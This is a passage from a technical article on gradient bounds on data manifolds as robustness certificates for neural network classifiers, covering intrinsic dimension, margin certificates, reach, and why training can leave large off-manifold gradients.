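# Gradient bounds on data manifolds as a robustness guarantee, and how approximation error weakens them

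## Data manifolds, gradients and Lipschitz constants

A gradient bound on a data manifold limits how fast a learned function's output can change as its input moves from one realistic example to another. Such bounds are used in machine learning to study robustness, meaning when a small change to an input leaves a model's output nearly the same. Because the bound covers only inputs that resemble the data, it restricts the function less than a bound over the whole input space would. Its weakness is that it often applies to an ideal function, while people train and use a neural network that approximates that function.

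### Learned functions and adversarial perturbations

A learned function $f$ turns an input into an output by a rule that is learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. The input is a list of $D$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A neural network computes $f$ through layers of simple operations. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, which are the numbers inside those layers, until the outputs on the examples are close to the right answers. For simplicity, $f$ here returns a single number. In a problem with two classes, the sign of that number gives the class.

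High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not make such a function stable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that small additions to an input could produce large changes at a network's last layer. These additions are usually called adversarial perturbations. Under the standard definition, stated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a perturbation $\delta$ of an input $x$ with correct class $c^*$ is adversarial if the network assigns $x+\delta$ to a class other than $c^*$ and the size of $\delta$ is at most a fixed budget $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

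Training against such attacks helps, but the resulting classifiers still misclassify many attacked images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares classifiers built to resist these attacks. Its CIFAR-10 models classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, but their robust accuracy is only 27–64% at the 8/255 budget. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, robust accuracy is 26–64% at half that budget.

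### The manifold assumption

Choosing an image's $D$ pixel values at random almost always produces static. The manifold assumption is that real data lie on or near a smooth surface $M$, the data manifold, whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than $D$. The dimension of a surface is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small patch of it. For example, a circle in the plane has $d=1$ and $D=2$.

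Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two reasons for believing that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Slightly changing the contrast or brightness of a natural image produces another natural image close to it, and random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) applied it to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but 86 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 for 95%. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, 98 directions account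 for 90% and 216 for 95%.

These counts are only a rough guide to $d$ because they describe flat surfaces. A circle is one-dimensional, but its variance spans two components because it curves. The remaining 10% of the variance could be noise or detail that the classes depend on.

Methods that allow for curvature use distances to nearest neighbours instead. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a small radius $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$, so the distances from that point to its successive neighbours can be used to estimate $d$. Pope and colleagues estimated 7–13 dimensions for MNIST this way, 13–26 for CIFAR-10, and 26–43 for ImageNet, using images of 150,528 numbers each. They tested the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

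Estimates from other methods differ, sometimes widely. For the digit 1 in MNIST, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports values from about 8 to about 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a generative model and estimates about 97 for the whole of MNIST. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the common neighbour-based estimators underestimate the dimension, and by more as the true dimension rises. The paper also describes the manifold hypothesis itself as still under debate. Even 97 is about an eighth of 784, so the estimates still support $d$ being much smaller than the number of pixels, though its exact value is much less certain.

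Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that image data lie on several disconnected surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one per class, rather than on a single surface. To test this, they compared a single generator with one generator per class, using the same computing budget. A continuous generator fed with connected noise can only produce a connected set of images, so separate generators should do better if the data are in separate pieces. On MNIST, using one generator per class lowered an error score for generated images from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data at random raised it to 23.7. On CIFAR-100, one generator per class did worse than a single generator of this type, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

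### Three gradients

At a point $x$ of $M$, the tangent directions are those in which a path can leave $x$ while staying on the surface. There are $d$ independent tangent directions, and the remaining $D-d$ directions, perpendicular to all of them, are the normal directions. Any small change to an input is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, says that mild edits that preserve the statistics of natural images move an image approximately along the manifold, while pixelation or strong defocus blur moves it mostly off the manifold. This is an interpretation, since nobody can write down the manifold of natural images.

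The ambient gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the ordinary gradient, the list of the rates at which $f$ changes with each of the $D$ input coordinates. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length, or norm, is the rate of increase in that direction. Splitting it into its tangent and normal parts gives

$$\nabla f(x) = \nabla_M f(x) + \nabla_N f(x).$$

The first term is the manifold gradient and the second is the normal gradient. *An Adaptive Smoothing Algorithm for Non-Lipschitz Optimization on Manifolds with Complexity Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual way to compute the manifold gradient, by projecting the ambient gradient onto the tangent directions. The two terms are perpendicular, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the ambient gradient.

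A linear function on the unit circle shows all three. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2$. The ambient gradient is $(3,4)$ everywhere, with norm 5. At the point $(\cos t,\sin t)$ the unit tangent is $(-\sin t,\cos t)$ and the unit normal is $(\cos t,\sin t)$, so

$$\|\nabla_M f\| = |4\cos t-3\sin t|,\qquad \|\nabla_N f\| = |3\cos t+4\sin t|.$$

| Point | Ambient gradient | Manifold gradient | Normal gradient |
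|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |

At $(0.6,0.8)$ the function reaches its maximum on the circle, so its manifold gradient vanishes even though the ambient gradient does not.

The manifold gradient depends only on the values of $f$ on the manifold. Adding $10(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)$ to $f$ doesn't change its values on the circle, so the manifold gradient at $(1,0)$ is still $(0,4)$, but the normal gradient grows from $(3,0)$ to $(23,0)$. We cannot distinguish the two functions from data on the circle, and Melamed and colleagues prove that trained networks can have large normal gradients.

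### Distance and Lipschitz constants

A gradient describes change at one point, so comparing two separate points requires a distance. The Euclidean distance $\|p-q\|$ is measured along a straight line, which may pass through regions that contain no data. The geodesic distance $d_M(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $q$ that stays on $M$ or, if no path is shortest, the greatest lower bound on the lengths of such paths. Opposite points on the unit circle have a Euclidean distance of 2 and a geodesic distance of $\pi$.

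Each distance has its own Lipschitz constant. In the ambient space it is the smallest $K$ such that

$$|f(p)-f(q)| \le K\,\|p-q\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, treat this number as the basic measure of a network's sensitivity to perturbations. The constant on the manifold, as Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, define it, is the smallest $L$ such that

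$$|f(p)-f(q)| \le L\,d_M(p,q)$$

for all pairs of points on $M$. Most networks have a finite constant of either kind, because their layers are Lipschitz and a chain of Lipschitz operations is Lipschitz too. What matters is the size. Small constants rule out small adversarial perturbations, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* already noted, but a large upper bound on the constant does not prove that any exist.

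A path along the surface is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the manifold constant is never larger than the ambient one, and it can be far smaller. Take a unit circle with a gap of 0.1 radians cut out of it, and let $f$ be the distance along the arc from one end. On the arc, $f$ changes at rate 1, so its manifold Lipschitz constant is 1. But the two ends are only about 0.1 apart in a straight line, while their outputs differ by about 6.2, so any extension of $f$ to the plane has an ambient constant of at least about 62.

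Cerviño and colleagues make a similar point with two classes arranged as a pair of half-moons. A classifier has to change its output between the moons. An ambient bound penalises rapid change even where there are no data, whereas a manifold bound does not. That freedom is useful for classification, but it also means that the manifold constant alone gives little information about the effect of perturbations that step off the surface.

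### Why a gradient bound is a Lipschitz bound

For a differentiable function on a connected manifold, the Lipschitz condition with constant $L$ holds exactly when $\|\nabla_M f(x)\|\le L$ at every point. Bounding the gradient is useful because nobody can check every pair of points, and a condition on single points is much easier to build into training.

Suppose first that the gradient bound holds. Let $\gamma$ be a shortest path from $p$ to $q$, travelled at unit speed, so that its length is $T=d_M(p,q)$. As the input moves along $\gamma$, the output changes at a rate equal to the inner product of the manifold gradient with the velocity $\gamma'$. If the gradient is continuous, integrating this rate gives

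$$|f(q)-f(p)| = \left|\int_0^T \langle \nabla_M f(\gamma(s)),\gamma'(s)\rangle\,ds\right| \le \int_0^T \|\nabla_M f(\gamma(s))\|\,ds \le L\,d_M(p,q).$$

The first inequality holds because the velocity has norm 1. Azagra, Ferrera and López-Mesas (2003) prove the same result in *Nonsmooth analysis and Hamilton-Jacobi equations on Riemannian manifolds* using the mean value theorem, which needs only differentiability. A shortest path exists whenever the manifold is connected and complete (roughly, it has no missing points or edges). If there is no shortest path, Azagra and colleagues use a path longer than $d_M(p,q)$ by an arbitrarily small amount, then let the extra length go to zero.

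Now suppose that the Lipschitz condition holds, and let $x$ be a point where the manifold gradient is not zero. Along the unit-speed geodesic that starts at $x$ in the direction of the gradient, the output changes by at most $Lt$ over a short distance $t$, so its average rate of change is at most $L$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, this rate approaches $\|\nabla_M f(x)\|$, which is therefore also at most $L$.

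The path in the first half has to stay on $M$ because the bound holds only there. In the ambient space, the same argument uses a straight segment, which is why Luo and colleagues equate the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient norm on a convex domain, one that contains the segment between any two of its points. The equivalence also depends on $M$ being connected. If the data fall into separate pieces, as Brown and colleagues found for images, no path joins them, and the geodesic distance between them is infinite by convention. The equivalence then holds within each piece, but the bound doesn't limit how much the output differs between pieces.

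Many networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist. Azagra, Ferrera and colleagues (2006), in *Smooth Approximation of Lipschitz functions on Riemannian manifolds*, show that this matters little in theory, because any Lipschitz function on a manifold can be approximated as closely in value as one likes by a smooth function whose Lipschitz constant is larger by an arbitrarily small amount. However, a given network may not be able to compute that smooth function.

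### Every point, the average point, the sampled points

The proof uses the gradient bound at every point along the path, so bounding the average of $\|\nabla_M f\|^2$ over the data by $L^2$ is not enough. For example, a function on the circle could be flat except on 1% of the circumference, where its slope has size 10. Its average squared slope is about 1, so it satisfies the average bound with $L=1$, but its Lipschitz constant is 10. Cerviño and colleagues object to average penalties because gentle slopes in one region can offset steep ones in another.

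The other weaker condition bounds the gradient at each of a finite set of sampled points. In practice some version of this is unavoidable, because the manifold is unknown and only samples from it are available. If 100 points are drawn independently and uniformly from the same circle, the probability that they all miss the steep 1% is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Ruling out a missed steep region requires information about how quickly the gradient can vary between samples.

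### The ideal function and its stand-in

A gradient bound that holds at every point of the manifold $M$ still applies only to one function. Theoretical arguments often start from an ideal function $\varphi$, chosen from a larger set than the parametric class, which is the set of functions a given network can represent as its weights vary. Cerviño and colleagues assume that the network can approximate any such $\varphi$ closely. For each tolerance $\nu>0$, some choice of weights keeps both the network's output and its manifold gradient within $\nu$ of those of $\varphi$ at every point of $M$. The gradient condition is needed because two functions can have similar values but very different gradients. If $\varphi$ meets the gradient bound $L$ everywhere on $M$, does the network approximating it also meet the bound, and if not, by how much can it exceed $L$?

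## How a gradient bound limits the effect of a perturbation

For a classifier, the gradient bound $L$ gives a distance that an input can move along the manifold without changing the predicted class. This distance follows from the Lipschitz inequality, but it holds only under four conditions, and the usual adversarial perturbations violate at least one of them.

### The margin certificate

Suppose that $f$ chooses between two classes by its sign, and that $f(x)>0$. The margin at $x$ is $|f(x)|$, which measures how far the output is from zero, the value at which the decision changes. If $f$ has a manifold Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, every point $x'$ on $M$ satisfies

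$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d_M(x,x').$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $d_M(x,x') < f(x)/L$, so $f(x')$ has the same sign as $f(x)$. Reversing the signs covers the case $f(x)<0$. The decision therefore cannot change at any point of $M$ whose geodesic distance from $x$ is less than

$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{L}.$$

A radius that comes with such a proof is a certificate. An output of 0.6 with $L=2$, for example, certifies a radius of 0.3.

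Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) state the same formula in *LipNeXt* for Euclidean distance and the ambient Lipschitz constant. The definitions of robustness and the Lipschitz condition in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), apply to any distance between inputs, so the geodesic version needs no new theory.

The certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and it can be much smaller than that distance. On the unit circle, let $f$ be the height $x_2$, so the boundary is the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. At angle $t$ the output is $\sin t$ and the slope along the circle is $\cos t$, so $L=1$. At $t=0.1$ the certified radius is 0.0998 and the true distance along the circle is 0.1. At the top of the circle the certified radius is 1, but the true distance is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, because $f$ flattens toward the top while the certificate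 is computed from the steepest slope.

Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong at $x$, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual score, certified robust accuracy, therefore counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the chosen radius.

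With more than two classes, a classifier computes a score $f_j$ for each class and picks the class $c$ with the highest one. Class $j$ can overtake $c$ only if $f_c-f_j$ falls to zero, so the two-class argument applies to each difference. Writing $L_{cj}$ for the manifold Lipschitz constant of $f_c-f_j$, the certified radius is

$$r(x) = \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{cj}}.$$

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves the Euclidean version. Suppose three classes have scores 2.0, 1.1 and 0.5, and the differences between the first score and the other two have Lipschitz constants 3 and 10. The second score cannot exceed the first within a distance of $0.9/3=0.3$, and the third cannot exceed it within $1.5/10=0.15$. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 0.15. It comes from the class with the lowest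 score because the difference between that score and the first can change faster.

Bounding each score separately is simpler but guarantees a smaller radius. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, each difference between scores has a constant of at most 10, and the radius drops to $0.9/10=0.09$. Brau and colleagues bound the vector of all scores together. If the Euclidean length of its change is at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, each difference changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ times that distance.

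### Why $L$ means nothing without the margin

Dividing $f$ by 1,000 doesn't change any decision. It divides both the Lipschitz constant $L$ and every margin by 1,000, so every certified radius stays the same. A small $L$ or a large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Training has to fix the scale of the outputs. Cerviño and colleagues do this by looking for the smallest $L$ among functions whose average loss is below a set level. Shrinking the outputs towards zero would generally push the loss above that level. But a limit on the average loss does not guarantee a margin for each input, so some inputs may be certified only against very small perturbations.

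Geometry limits the margins too. If $p$ and $q$ lie on the same connected manifold and receive opposite classes, their outputs have opposite signs, so $|f(p)|+|f(q)|=|f(p)-f(q)|\le L\,d_M(p,q)$. Dividing by $L$ gives

$$r(p)+r(q)\le d_M(p,q).$$

The two certified regions can touch but not overlap, so no choice of $f$ gives both points a radius greater than half the distance between them.

### Staying on the manifold and bounding the whole path

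The certificate relies on four conditions. The perturbed input must lie on $M$, the gradient bound must hold along an entire path from the original input to it, geodesic distance must be the relevant measure of perturbation size, and $f$ must be Lipschitz.

A perturbation that leaves $M$ breaks the condition that the input stays on the manifold, since $L$ places no limit on the normal gradient.

The need for a bound along the path comes from the integral behind the Lipschitz inequality, which adds up the slope over the entire route. A function can be flat at $x$ and fall steeply just beyond it, so a small gradient at $x$ alone certifies nothing. But the route doesn't wander far. Every point on a shortest path from $x$ to $x'$ is at least as close to $x$ as $x'$ is. If the manifold gradient has norm at most $L_R$ at every point within geodesic distance $R$ of $x$, the decision cannot change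 within

$$\min\left\{R,\ \frac{|f(x)|}{L_R}\right\}.$$

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem has this local form, with a Euclidean ball of radius $R$ around $x$, and allows the $R$ that gives the largest certified radius. This radius can be much larger than the one from a global bound. For example, if the margin is 0.4 and the gradient norm is at most 1 within distance 0.5 of $x$ but rises to 10 elsewhere, the global bound gives a certified radius of 0.04 and the local bound gives 0.4.

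Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a good classifier should vary little within large regions and change sharply between them. A global Lipschitz constant reflects only the sharp changes. In their experiments, local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than global ones. Both kinds of bound must hold at every point of the region, not only at sampled points.

### The horseshoe

Geodesic distance is often the wrong measure of an attack's size, because adversarial budgets limit the change in pixel values. Two inputs can be close in pixel values but far apart along the manifold.

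The unit circle with a gap of 0.1 radians is again an extreme case. Let $\theta$ be the distance along this arc from one tip, so $\theta$ is about 6.18 at the other. The function $f=\theta-3.09$ puts the two halves of the arc in different classes and still has $L=1$. The margin at each tip is about 3.09, so the certificate covers every point within that distance along the arc, which is the tip's entire half.

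The other tip belongs to the other class and is only about 0.1 away in a straight line, so the ambient constant is at least about 62. Shifting an input by 0.1 can move it to an ordinary data point on the manifold and reverse the decision. The certificate remains true because the geodesic distance between the tips is 6.18, but it does not protect against this perturbation.

### Reach

We can use a number called the reach to tell when this can happen. The medial axis of $M$ is the set of points in the ambient space with more than one nearest point on $M$. The reach $\tau$ is the smallest distance from $M$ to its medial axis. For a full circle of radius 1, the medial axis is the centre, so the reach is 1. For the horseshoe, the midpoint between the tips is equally close to both, so the reach is only about 0.05.

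*Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (Lieutier and Wintraecken, 2024) shows that the reach of a compact set is the smaller of a local quantity and a global one. On a smooth manifold without edges, the local quantity is the radius of the tightest bend. The global quantity is half the width of the narrowest bottleneck, where a bottleneck is a pair of points on $M$ at opposite ends of a ball that contains no other part of $M$. The horseshoe's tightest bend has radius 1, but its gap is a narrow bottleneck, so its reach is small.

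For two points $p$ and $q$ of $M$ with $\|p-q\|<2\tau$, the geodesic distance satisfies

$$\|p-q\| \le d_M(p,q) \le 2\tau\arcsin\frac{\|p-q\|}{2\tau}.$$

*The Chordal Distance Transform of Geometric Loops and its Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the inequality in this form. On a circle of radius $\tau$ the upper bound is exact, since the right-hand side is the length of the arc above a chord of length $\|p-q\|$. So on a manifold with reach $\tau$, the route between nearby points is never longer than it would be on such a circle. For perturbations no longer than $\tau$, the geodesic distance exceeds the Euclidean distance by at most about 5%.

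Solving the inequality for $\|p-q\|$ turns a geodesic certificate $r$ into a Euclidean one. A perturbation that ends on $M$ cannot change the decision if its length is less than

$$2\tau\sin\frac{r}{2\tau}\quad\text{when } r<\pi\tau,\qquad\text{or } 2\tau\ \text{ when } r\ge\pi\tau.$$

The table applies this to a geodesic certificate of 0.3.

| Reach $\tau$ | Euclidean radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 |
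| 0.2 | 0.273 |
| 0.1 | 0.199 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 |

With the horseshoe's reach of 0.05, even the geodesic radius of 3.09 at a tip converts to a Euclidean radius of only 0.1, the width of the gap. Reach is a property of the data, so training cannot increase it, and nobody knows its value for natural images. The conversion is mainly useful for showing how large a Euclidean radius a geodesic certificate could give.

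### Functions whose gradient is zero almost everywhere

The remaining condition is that $f$ is Lipschitz. This condition is needed because Cerviño and colleagues impose their gradient bound almost everywhere, which means the bound may fail on a set of measure zero, such as a few isolated points on a curve. If $f$ isn't Lipschitz, all of its change can happen on that set.

A gradient bound that holds only almost everywhere does not by itself limit the effect of a perturbation, as a hard threshold shows. Let $f(t)=-1$ for $t<0$ and $f(t)=1$ for $t\ge 0$. The gradient is zero except at $t=0$, where it does not exist, so $f$ satisfies the bound almost everywhere for any positive $L$. With $L=0.001$, the certificate would give every point a radius of 1,000, but moving from $t=-0.0001$ to $t=0$ changes the decision.

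Making the function continuous isn't enough. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=1$. To build it, give the function the value $1/2$ on the middle third of the interval. On the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, give it the values $1/4$ and $3/4$, and continue in the same way with the four pieces that are left. The flat parts have total length

$$\frac13+\frac29+\frac4{27}+\cdots = 1,$$

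so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives 0 instead of the actual rise of 1. The function is not Lipschitz, since between $t=0$ and $t=3^{-n}$ it rises by $2^{-n}$, and the ratio $(3/2)^n$ grows without limit.

A gradient bound that holds almost everywhere is enough if $f$ is Lipschitz with any finite constant. For example, if $f$ has Lipschitz constant 1,000,000 but its manifold gradient has norm at most $L$ almost everywhere, then its Lipschitz constant on a connected manifold is at most $L$. A particular path might lie entirely in the set where the gradient bound fails, but almost all slightly shifted paths meet that set only in zero length. Along those paths, $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the path length, and by continuity the same is true of the original path. The result covers networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero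 and their input, because these networks are Lipschitz despite their kinks.

The final class label is never Lipschitz unless it is constant, as Brau and colleagues note, because it jumps at the decision boundary. The certificate therefore has to use the scores from which the classifier picks the label. A network can also contain a jump earlier. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, considers a fragile network with an added first step that rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The combined function has zero gradient almost everywhere but is about as fragile as the original network.

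Goodfellow was criticizing CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates a network's Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points. CLEVER is intended only for Lipschitz functions, so he also replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz. A gradient bound that held at every point would have to account for the ramps, but a random sample will almost certainly miss them if they are narrow enough. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so it is likely to include points outside any region where the gradient is misleadingly small. It treats staircase layers as a separate case. This reply answers the concern about small flat regions, but Goodfellow's function is flat everywhere except on the ramps, which can occupy an arbitrarily small share of the inputs.

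### Gaps between classes

If the data lie on several disconnected pieces, the certificate covers only the piece that contains $x$. This makes classification easier. For example, if two classes lie on separate pieces, $f$ can equal 1 on one piece and $-1$ on the other. Its manifold gradient is then zero everywhere, so it separates the classes perfectly and satisfies the gradient bound for every positive $L$.

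The certified radius can then be arbitrarily large, but it protects only against perturbations within the piece. An input that crosses to the other piece changes class, and the bound does not limit $f$ at points between the pieces.

Brown and colleagues found evidence of this structure in image data and illustrate it with handwritten digits. One can probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but the images between a 2 and an 8 would be neither. If each class were one separate piece of the manifold, moving continuously along the manifold could not change an image's true class. A gradient bound would then help keep predictions consistent within each class. This is how Cerviño and colleagues can classify two half-moons from one labelled point in each.

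An attacker can cross from one class to another more easily when the classes are closer together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table below, SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

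| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate and very noisy images in the last two datasets. In all four, the distance is more than twice the attack budget, so the usual attacks are too small to turn one of these images into another with a different label. Closer pairs may exist in the full distribution, but Yang and colleagues found similar distances between test and training images, which suggests that such pairs are rare. Successful attacks on these datasets are therefore more likely to end at points off the manifold, where a manifold bound does not apply, than to work like the jump across the horseshoe.

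### Choosing between an ambient and a manifold bound

The main argument for an ambient bound is that it covers every direction in which an attacker can move a point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model an attacker who picks any point on the data manifold $M$ and moves it by up to $\epsilon$ in any direction. A robust classifier must then be correct throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around $M$. The tube has the full dimension $D$ even though $M$ has only dimension $d$. An ambient constant $K$ certifies a Euclidean radius of $|f(x)|/K$ in every direction, and this certificate does not require knowing the location or reach of $M$.

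An ambient bound is also easier to compute. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. That product is often far too large for an ordinary network, but designers can build every layer to have constant 1. The network then has a constant of at most 1, and Brau and colleagues note that running it once gives both the prediction and its certificate.

An obvious worry is that an ambient bound makes accurate classification impossible. Yang and colleagues show that it need not if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose the two classes occupy sets $X^+$ and $X^-$ at least $2r$ apart, and define

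$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,X^+)}{2r}.$$

Moving $x$ by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so $f$ has an ambient constant of at most $1/r$. On $X^+$ the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so $f\ge 1$. Likewise, $f\le -1$ on $X^-$. So $f$ classifies every data point correctly, with a certified radius of at least $r$. For the CIFAR-10 training images $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

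The construction uses the exact sets $X^+$ and $X^-$, which a learner does not have, so distance between the classes makes a robust classifier possible but does not guarantee that one can be learned. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

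Networks with ambient bounds have often fitted the data poorly. Hu and colleagues report that earlier ones underfitted even CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet, and that most had no more than 32 million parameters. Their own design scales to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified robust accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a Euclidean radius of 1. The poor fit was therefore partly due to how the earlier networks were engineered.

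The case for a manifold bound is strongest when inputs that are close in ambient space need different outputs. On the horseshoe, a function with ambient constant 1 can differ by at most 0.1 between the tips, so it cannot represent position along the arc, which differs by 6.18. A function with a manifold bound of 1 can represent this position, and it can also change quickly between separate classes, as with Cerviño and colleagues' half-moons.

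A manifold bound is also natural when the manifold is known in advance. Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues (2026), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds*, build networks with geodesic Lipschitz constant 1 on spaces such as the symmetric positive definite matrices, which include the invertible covariance matrices used in statistics. If the inputs are always matrices of this kind, even when they contain errors, perturbations stay on the manifold. They trained these networks to remove noise and used them to reconstruct covariance matrices from incomplete data, with better results than the baselines they tested. For images, there is no known explicit description of the manifold that could be used to design the layers.

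Yang and colleagues' theorem requires the ambient Lipschitz condition only within distance $r$ of the data, which suggests a compromise. On the horseshoe, we can take $r=0.04$ and extend the position along the arc to nearby points using their angle around the centre. These points are at least 0.96 from the centre, so the extended function changes at a rate of at most $1/0.96$, or about 1.04. The steep change occurs only in the middle of the gap, more than 0.04 from either tip. The function keeps its values on the manifold, and its local Lipschitz constant near the data is 1.04 instead of 62. Such a bound limits the normal gradient as well as the manifold gradient, so it also protects against small steps off the manifold.

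## Perturbations that leave the data manifold

A manifold gradient bound does not limit the normal gradient. Suppose the data lie on the line $x_2=0$ in the plane, and let $f(x_1,x_2)=Kx_2$. The function $f$ is zero on the data, so its manifold gradient is zero and satisfies the bound for every positive $L$. Its normal gradient has norm $K$, which can be arbitrarily large, and moving an input off the line by a distance $h$ changes the output by $Kh$.

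Adding 1 to this function gives a classifier, $1+Kx_2$, that puts every data point in the positive class with a margin of 1. We can make the manifold certificate $|f(x)|/L$ as large as we like by taking $L$ small, but a downward step slightly longer than $1/K$ still changes the decision. With $K=1000$, that step is about 0.001.

### Tangent and normal steps

Suppose that $M$ is flat, meaning a linear subspace such as a plane through the origin. Any perturbation $\delta$ is then the sum of a tangent part $u$ and a normal part $v$. Move from $x$ to $x+u$ first. This step stays on $M$, so the output changes by at most $L\|u\|$. Then move straight off the manifold to $x+u+v$. If the normal gradient has norm at most $N$ along this second step,

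$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le L\|u\| + N\|v\|.$$

The order matters. If we left the manifold first, the tangent step would take place where the bound $L$ does not apply.

The bound $N$ has to apply off the manifold as well as on it. The function $1-Kx_2^2$ has zero normal gradient at every data point, but its sign changes at a distance of $1/\sqrt K$ from the line. If the normal gradient has norm at most $N_0$ on $M$ and changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance, a normal step of length $h$ changes the output by at most $N_0h+Hh^2/2$.

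For perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the largest value of $L\|u\|+N\|v\|$ is $\epsilon\sqrt{L^2+N^2}$, so the certified radius is $|f(x)|/\sqrt{L^2+N^2}$. With a margin of 0.5, $L=1$ and $N=10$, the certified radius is 0.5 on the manifold but 0.0498 for all directions. Reducing $L$ to zero would only raise the latter to 0.05.

On a curved manifold the tangent step itself leaves the surface, so we use nearest points instead. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the reach $\tau$, the perturbed input has a single nearest point $p$ on $M$. Both $x$ and $p$ are within $\epsilon$ of the perturbed input, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Going from $x$ to $p$ along $M$ and then straight out to the perturbed input gives

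$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le 2\tau L\arcsin\frac{\epsilon}{\tau} + N\epsilon,$$

where $N$ now bounds the rate of change along the straight part. For small $\epsilon$ the right-hand side is about $(2L+N)\epsilon$.

### Why training can leave a large normal gradient

In the examples above we chose $K$ by hand. Melamed and colleagues prove that ordinary training can also leave a large normal gradient. They study a network with one layer of $m$ hidden ReLU units,

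$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,\langle w_i,x\rangle).$$

Each entry of each weight vector $w_i$ is initialized independently from a Gaussian with variance $1/D$. The output weights $a_i$ are $\pm1/\sqrt m$ with random signs and stay fixed, so gradient descent changes only the $w_i$. The data lie in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d$, which leaves $\ell=D-d$ normal directions. The proof requires no assumption about the number of data points or their arrangement within $P$.

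The derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to $w_i$ is $a_ix$ if unit $i$ is active, meaning that $\langle w_i,x\rangle$ is positive, and zero if that product is negative. Each training step therefore adds a linear combination of training inputs to $w_i$. These inputs all lie in $P$, so the components of $w_i$ in the $\ell$ directions normal to $P$ keep their random initial values throughout training. These components also have no effect on the output at any data point, so the training loss does not depend on them.

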